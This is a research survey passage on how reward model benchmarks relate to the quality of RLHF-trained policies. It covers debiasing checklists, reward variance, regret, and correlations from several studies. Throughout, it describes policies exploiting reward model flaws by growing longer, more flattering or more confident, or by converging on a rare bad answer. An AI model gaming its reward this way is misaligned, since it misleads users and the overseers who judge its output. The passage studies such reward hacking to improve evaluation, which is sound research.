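The second group includes methods with large reported gains. After DPO training with the Robust Reward Model, a policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and its answers became shorter. This is good evidence that the method helped. But length was the only cue measured in the policy's answers, so the policy could also have become more confident or more flattering. None of the 30 works measured a trained policy's confidence, although a length penalty is likely to change it.

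The survey doesn't show how often corrections fail. Most of the works lack the measurements needed to tell, and some of the evidence for the five failures comes from single training runs and comparisons without error bars.

### Objections and replies

The theorem proves that misleading cases exist, using four reference policies chosen to produce them. It doesn't establish how often a real policy resembles C or D. Lamparth and colleagues offer evidence that the conditions for substitution are common. They analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. A preference for short answers could therefore encourage flattery. But the link disappeared when they measured sycophancy with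 a separate yes-or-no verdict from the same models, and the GRPO experiment found no significant change in sycophancy as answers became shorter. A correlation between two cues doesn't establish that training will replace one with the other.

Benchmarks can still detect many faults. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score may already be badly wrong on answers close to those the policy started with, and that optimisation can exploit the error without moving the policy far. A test set of ordinary answers can reveal such an error. A bad benchmark result is therefore a good reason to reject a correction, though no result can establish that the correction worked.

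Another objection is that nobody has the true reward that the second theorem requires. Researchers can substitute answer keys or a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria, but the loss they find can depend on the substitute they choose. In the GRPO experiment, accuracy did not fall on MMLU but fell by 15 points on TriviaQA.

No one has a complete list of spurious cues. Lamparth and colleagues reply that a paper can limit its claim to "no substitution within the measured panel". Automated methods can suggest more cues to measure. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes one that generates explanations for a reward model's choices, picks out those unrelated to quality, and adds the suspected cues to rejected answers to make new training pairs. Researchers still need to measure cues found this way on fixed examples in the trained policy's answers.

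Correcting several cues at once, as Shinoda and colleagues do, leaves the policy fewer cues to exploit. But the policy can still exploit a cue that wasn't corrected, and the bias toward a corrected cue can return in answers unlike those used for the correction.

A policy's answers can also change without changing the average. If half of them became much more confident and the other half much less, average confidence would stay the same. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that the known biases in length, confidence and sycophancy mostly affect averages. Reporting the spread of each cue would cover some of the remaining cases with little extra work.

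### A checklist for debiasing papers

Lamparth and colleagues turn these results into recommendations for anyone who proposes a correction:

1. Optimise a policy with the original reward model and another with the corrected one, from the same reference policy, by best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run. Report the change in quality and in each cue.
2. Measure cues that the correction does not target. These should include at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and preferably formatting and hedging as well. State the list in the paper.
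3. Judge quality with an answer key or a judge that is independent of the reward model.
4. Report the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set of answers before and after the correction, so that readers can see whether its scale changed.
5. Repeat the comparison with at least two reference policies from different model families.
6. Fit the correction on at least two sets of answers with different kinds of annotators, such as people and language models, and check whether the outcome changes.
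7. Measure the remaining bias among answers to the same prompt as well as across all prompts.
8. If quality does not improve, try the correction at partial strength. An improvement at half strength, for example, would suggest that the full correction went too far. If no strength helps, the cue may have carried useful information about quality.

Benchmark builders should likewise publish results for optimised policies alongside accuracy, because the theorem still applies when a benchmark has more subsets or more answers per prompt.

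Following the checklist takes much more compute than running a benchmark. Comparing two reward models on two reference policies with four seeds each takes 16 training runs. Best-of-N is a first check that takes less compute because it needs no training. However, it can choose only among answers the reference policy already generates, so it may miss changes that appear only when the policy is trained.

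## Checking whether the score predicts the trained model

Training a policy on every candidate reward model costs too much for most developers, so they choose one by benchmark score and hope that a higher score means a better policy. To test this, researchers use each of many reward models to improve the same initial policy on the same prompts, evaluate the resulting policies without those reward models, and correlate the results with the benchmark scores.

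Whether a benchmark score predicts the trained model's performance depends on how the reward model is used to improve the policy. Best-of-N sampling chooses among answers the policy already writes, so only the order of the rewards matters. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between rewards, and it moves the policy towards answers that were rare or absent when training began. A reward model that orders the policy's usual answers correctly is therefore good enough for best-of-N but may fail in reinforcement learning. The results of reinforcement learning also vary with the settings and the random seed.

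### The same reward models under best-of-N and PPO

Malik and colleagues ran both kinds of check for RewardBench 2. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. For best-of-N, it generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The average RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the average test result. The Factuality subset predicted the results best. Focus and Ties predicted them less well, perhaps only because the seven tests don't require those skills.

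The researchers deliberately chose a weak policy because stronger ones gave so many right answers that the reward models had few wrong ones to reject. For a developer with a strong policy, the benchmark score may therefore matter less than 0.87 suggests.

For PPO, they trained the same policy with 17 reward models and averaged nine tests. The policy scored 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | After PPO | Best of 16 |
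|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, training prompts match PPO's | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| The same, with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Built on Tulu, training prompts differ from PPO's | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

In the first row, reward models almost 19 points apart on the benchmark produced policies within 1.2 points of each other. Much of that spread is probably chance, since two reward models trained with identical data and settings produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3. Benchmark scores were useful for identifying the reward models trained on flipped labels, but not for choosing among the decent ones.

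The last row is more surprising because the reward model with the highest benchmark score of the 17, at 72.6, raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model and the policy coming from different starting models. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training, but this fairly small difference had a large effect. With the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes, a reward model built on Tulu gave a policy score of 60.4, while two built on Llama Instruct gave 54.5 and 55.8. Lowering the KL penalty did not close the gap.

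The Llama-based reward models had the three best results under best-of-16, so they could rank this policy's ordinary answers. The problem probably comes from the score gaps or from the answers the policy reached during training, but the experiment doesn't show which. It also covers only one policy and three such reward models.

Across all 17 reward models, the published figures give a correlation of 0.72 between the RewardBench 2 score and the PPO result. The correlation falls to −0.72 when the three models trained on flipped labels are excluded. For the remaining 14 models, the correlation with best-of-16 results is 0.65. Someone who picked the top scorer from this mixed group for PPO would probably have ended up with one of the worse policies. RM-Bench, PPE and the original RewardBench have the same problem. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward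 model and use it on their own starting model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

### Accuracy and regret

Regret is how much a policy loses because its reward model was imperfect. Test scores don't measure regret, and measuring it requires the true reward. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used reward models as stand-ins for the true reward. They trained ten from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model then served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect copies, which gives 90 combinations.

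Write $J$ for a policy's average true reward, $\pi_0$ for the starting policy, $\pi_r$ for the policy optimised on the imperfect reward model and $\pi^*$ for the one optimised on the true reward with the same settings. Wen and colleagues measured

$$\frac{J(\pi_r) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Suppose the starting policy averages 2.0, the policy trained on the true reward averages 4.0, and the policy trained on the imperfect reward model averages 3.2. The ratio is then 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6, which means that training on the imperfect reward model produced 60% of the gain from training on the true reward.

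Accuracy on RewardBench had a correlation of 0.75 with this ratio under best-of-N and 0.64 under PPO. Accuracy therefore accounted for 56% and 41% of the variation in the ratio, so reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. The most accurate reward model was often not the best choice for PPO. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.52, where 1 would mean it always led to the best policy and 0.5 would mean it always led to the second best.

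Wen and colleagues then looked for test sets that predict regret better. Using answers from the policy itself didn't consistently help, and the quality of the answers mattered more. For best-of-N, the most predictive pairs contained a middling answer and a poor one, while for PPO they contained a very good answer and a middling one. PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model has to be right about the best answers. More answers per prompt also helped, even when the total number of labels stayed the same.

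Matching the benchmark subset to the subject of the task helped only under best-of-N. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the best-of-N result on mathematics, but only 0.15 with the PPO result. A developer training a mathematics tutor with PPO would have learned little about its likely performance from the mathematics subset.

These correlations may overstate how well the score predicts the trained model. Flipping labels at random varies how noisy the reward models are, but it doesn't give them the different biases that real reward models have and that training can amplify.

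*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a low average error doesn't guarantee low regret either. For example, suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except for one bad answer, which it scores 1 point above all the others. The starting policy writes that answer once in a million times, so the average error is one millionth of a point. At $\beta = 0.05$, the KL-optimal policy multiplies the answer's relative probability by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so it writes the bad answer 99.8% of the time. A test set of a few thousand answers would almost certainly not contain the bad answer.

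### Score gaps and the speed of training

A reward model can also put every answer in the right order and still be of little use in training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers that a particular policy writes to a prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\left[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\right].$$

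Reward variance is half the average squared gap between the rewards of two answers drawn independently from the policy. Suppose a policy writes two answers equally often, and two reward models both score the better one higher, the first by 0.1 and the second by 2.

| | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Reward variance | 0.0025 | 1 |
| Relative size of the first training step | 1 | 20 |
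| Better answer's final share at $\beta = 1$ | 52% | 88% |

The last row shows the KL-optimal policy, which training would reach if it ran for long enough. Razin and colleagues' first theorem is that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$. In the example, the first reward model's variance is 400 times smaller, so its minimum time is about seven times longer. The same limit applies to the true reward, because a policy that hardly changes can't improve much by any measure.

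According to the second theorem, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. For example, ten possible answers form 45 pairs. A reward model that scores the best answer far above the rest and ranks the other nine backwards gets 9 of the 45 right, or 20%. But it quickly moves the policy towards the best answer, while an accurate model with tiny gaps between its scores barely moves it. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer. It also assumes exact gradients, whereas real training uses estimates.

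The two reward models in the table differ only in scale, so multiplying the first one's scores by 20 would make them identical. Researchers usually normalise the scores before comparing reward models, and Razin and colleagues do so in their experiments. Some differences remain after normalisation. Suppose the policy writes answers A and B about half the time each and almost never writes nonsense. One reward model scores A, B and nonsense at 1, 0.9 and −1, and another scores them at 1, −0.9 and −1. The order and range are the same, but only the second model clearly separates A from B, the two answers the policy usually writes. GRPO often divides the scores by their spread within each group of answers, which would enlarge the gap of 0.1, but also any accidental gaps of that size.

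Reward variance depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one policy can give nearly equal scores to all of another's answers. That might explain some of the lineage effect in Malik and colleagues' results, though nobody has shown that it does. In experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a reward model with higher variance could give better results than training on the true reward. A developer can measure the variance before training, with little compute, by sampling several answers per prompt from the intended policy and scoring them. High variance alone doesn't show that a reward model is good, because a strong length bias also spreads out the scores.

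### Human votes as the outcome

Frick and colleagues compared benchmark scores with human judgements of the trained models. They used nine reward models, all with high RewardBench scores, to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers built preference pairs from its top-scoring answer (chosen) and an answer at a random lower rank (rejected), using the same random ranks for every reward model. They trained one policy on each reward model's pairs with DPO, then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024.

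The best policy received a rating of 1216 from the 12,190 votes, compared with 1178 for the untrained one. On Chatbot Arena's scale, that difference means people preferred the trained policy about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies rated slightly lower than the untrained one, but the differences were within the margin of error. One of those four was trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters.

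Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted these ratings better than any other measure, with a best correlation of 0.77. Agreement between a reward model's ranking of PPE's 20 language models and the human ranking predicted almost nothing. A reward model can rank the 20 models correctly while misjudging many single answers, because the errors average out. It can also rank models well by recognising a strong model's style, which doesn't help when one policy writes all the answers.

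Using a reward model's score on its weakest category of prompts, instead of its average score, raised the correlation between accuracy and the trained policy's performance to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training. The reward models in this group that scored higher on RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

The best predictor was one of dozens of measures that the researchers compared, and with only nine reward models, some would correlate well by luck. DPO also trains on a fixed set of the starting policy's answers, so this experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a policy's answers become very different from those. Frick and colleagues limit their conclusion to this policy and this training method.

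### Larger reward models and better reasons

The newer evidence comes from developers of reasoning models. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a technical report from NVIDIA, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same kind of preference data and used each to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. In order of size, the reward models scored 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2 on RewardBench.

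After adjustment for style, the largest reward model produced the best policy on ArenaHard, where a language model judges answers to difficult user prompts. That policy's accuracy on a mathematics competition was also about 3% higher than that of the policy trained with the smallest reward model, while results on code differed by at most 1%. The policy trained with the smallest reward model raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers, and its ArenaHard result was much better without the style adjustment.

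A three-point gap on RewardBench therefore went with a large difference in reliance on length. But size and benchmark score rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The comparison may also make the small reward models look weaker than they are, because it used a training recipe without a KL penalty. Wang, Lee and colleagues found that small reward models need that penalty, among other measures, to keep training stable. They conclude that a low RewardBench score usually predicts a poor policy, but that the highest score doesn't reliably identify the best reward model.

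They also found that reinforcement learning often became unstable or collapsed when its prompts were unlike those in the reward model's preference data, so they took the prompts from that data. Malik and colleagues likewise got weaker results from mismatched prompts.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer in *R-Align*. Two of these models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.7% and 74.1%) and on two other benchmarks. Yet a policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward rose.

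Lai and colleagues checked whether reward models chose the right answer for the right reasons. They call a correct choice made for the wrong reasons spurious correctness. In one of their examples, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and a reward model picks the kind answer over the clinical one because it has a bulleted list. They had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair, based on the label or, for HelpSteer3, on the annotators' own comments. Gemini then judged whether the reward model's explanation contained the deciding reasons. RRM-32B's explanation failed this check in 59.0% of the HelpSteer3 pairs that it got right, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

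The fidelity score counts an item only if both the choice and the explanation are right. On HelpSteer3, it correlated at 0.95 with the average test results of the trained policies, while plain accuracy correlated at 0.37. The contrast was similar on the other two benchmarks.

One training run, which used the reward model RRM-32B, accounts for most of that contrast. Lai and colleagues publish full results for six other reward models, and among these the correlations are 0.90 for the fidelity score and 0.81 for accuracy. The paper shows results for RRM-32B's policy only as a curve, so its average has to be inferred, but adding it at about 54.8 reproduces both published correlations. RRM-32B had above-average accuracy, a very low fidelity score and a poor policy, so including it lowers the correlation for accuracy and raises the one for fidelity.

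A comparison within the study is more convincing. Lai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model in two ways, once rewarding only correct choices and once also requiring a sound explanation. The two versions had nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 (72.9% and 73.1%), but the version that also required a sound explanation had a higher fidelity score (47.8% versus 40.4%), and its policy had a higher average score (59.7 versus 57.6). In the 14-billion-parameter model, rewarding only correct choices raised accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5% but also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%.

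The fidelity score comes closer than accuracy to separating learned preferences from cues, but it has two weaknesses. First, a reward model may not have made its choice for the reasons it gives in its written explanation. Second, because Gemini wrote the references and did the checking, the score partly measures agreement with Gemini. Gemini 3 Pro had by far the lowest rate of spurious correctness on all three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues did compare Gemini's checks with those of human annotators, and they acknowledge that a pair can have more than one valid explanation.

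### How few reward models the correlations rest on

In these studies, each reward model counts as one data point, no matter how many prompts or votes were used to measure it. The table gives rough 95% intervals for the main correlations, calculated with the usual approximation and assuming the reward models are independent.

| Study and outcome | Reward models | Correlation | Rough interval |
|---|---|---|---|
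| Malik and colleagues, best-of-N | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| The same, PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| The same, PPO, without flipped labels | 14 | −0.72 | −0.91 to −0.31 |
| Frick and colleagues, DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Lai and colleagues, accuracy | 7 (inferred) | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| The same, fidelity score | 7 (inferred) | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because many of the reward models share a base model or training data. The two PPO rows also show how much a correlation depends on which reward models the researchers include. Adding a few very bad ones almost guarantees a positive correlation, because any sensible benchmark will score them below the rest. It would be more useful to test only reward models that a developer might choose, and to train at least two policies with each to measure the effect of chance.

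*Personalized RewardBench* bases its correlations on too few data points. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to steer a policy with half a billion parameters and had a language model judge the answers against each user's wishes. The rank correlation between benchmark and outcome was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. A random order of six models would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time, so these results are weak evidence that the benchmark is "a faithful predictor", as the paper claims. Ma and colleagues reply that each accuracy rests on roughly a thousand pairs. That makes the accuracies precise, but the correlation still has only six points.

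Many benchmark papers also check only best-of-N, where the correlation tends to be higher. For example, *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a positive correlation for a benchmark on psychological counselling. That result doesn't show whether the benchmark would help a developer choose a reward model for reinforcement learning.

### What the outcome measures

A benchmark can perfectly predict a trained policy's results and still reveal little about human preferences if those results measure something else. Most of the tests that Malik and colleagues used have known answers. A reward model that leads to high scores on them has helped a policy solve problems and follow instructions. People want those things, but the tests don't show whether people would like the policy's answers.

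When a language model judges the policy, the correlation can come from a bias that the benchmark and the judge share. Suppose the benchmark's labels and the judge both favour long answers. Reward models with a stronger length bias then score higher on the benchmark, and their policies write longer answers, which the judge prefers. The benchmark would predict the outcome very well, even though the answers had only become longer. This is a realistic worry because, in Singhal and colleagues' experiment, policies trained on a reward for length alone won about as often before model judges as policies trained on a learned reward.

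The choice of tests can also decide whether a policy seems to have improved at all. In *R-Align*, training raised the best policy's average score from 53.9 to 61.7. Its scores rose by 13 to 34 points on the three tests that use a language model as judge, but fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points on the five tests with checkable answers. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, training an 8-billion-parameter policy with the largest reward model raised its ArenaHard score from 70.0 to 90.1 but lowered its score on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, from 70.8 to 50.1. A reward-model benchmark that predicted one of these changes well would have predicted the other badly. Wang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the qualities their reward model favoured can conflict with strict instructions.

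Human votes are better evidence, and among these studies only Frick and colleagues collected them for trained policies. But the votes in their benchmark and the votes on their policies came from users of the same website, so any preference those users had for length or formatting would affect both. When the researchers adjusted the final ratings for style, the correlations with the human part of PPE fell slightly, while those with the correctness part did not change. Accuracy on human votes therefore probably predicted the ratings partly because both reflected style. To measure the effect of style, a developer can have people compare the trained policies' answers without knowing which policy wrote them, and report the results separately for answers of similar length and formatting.
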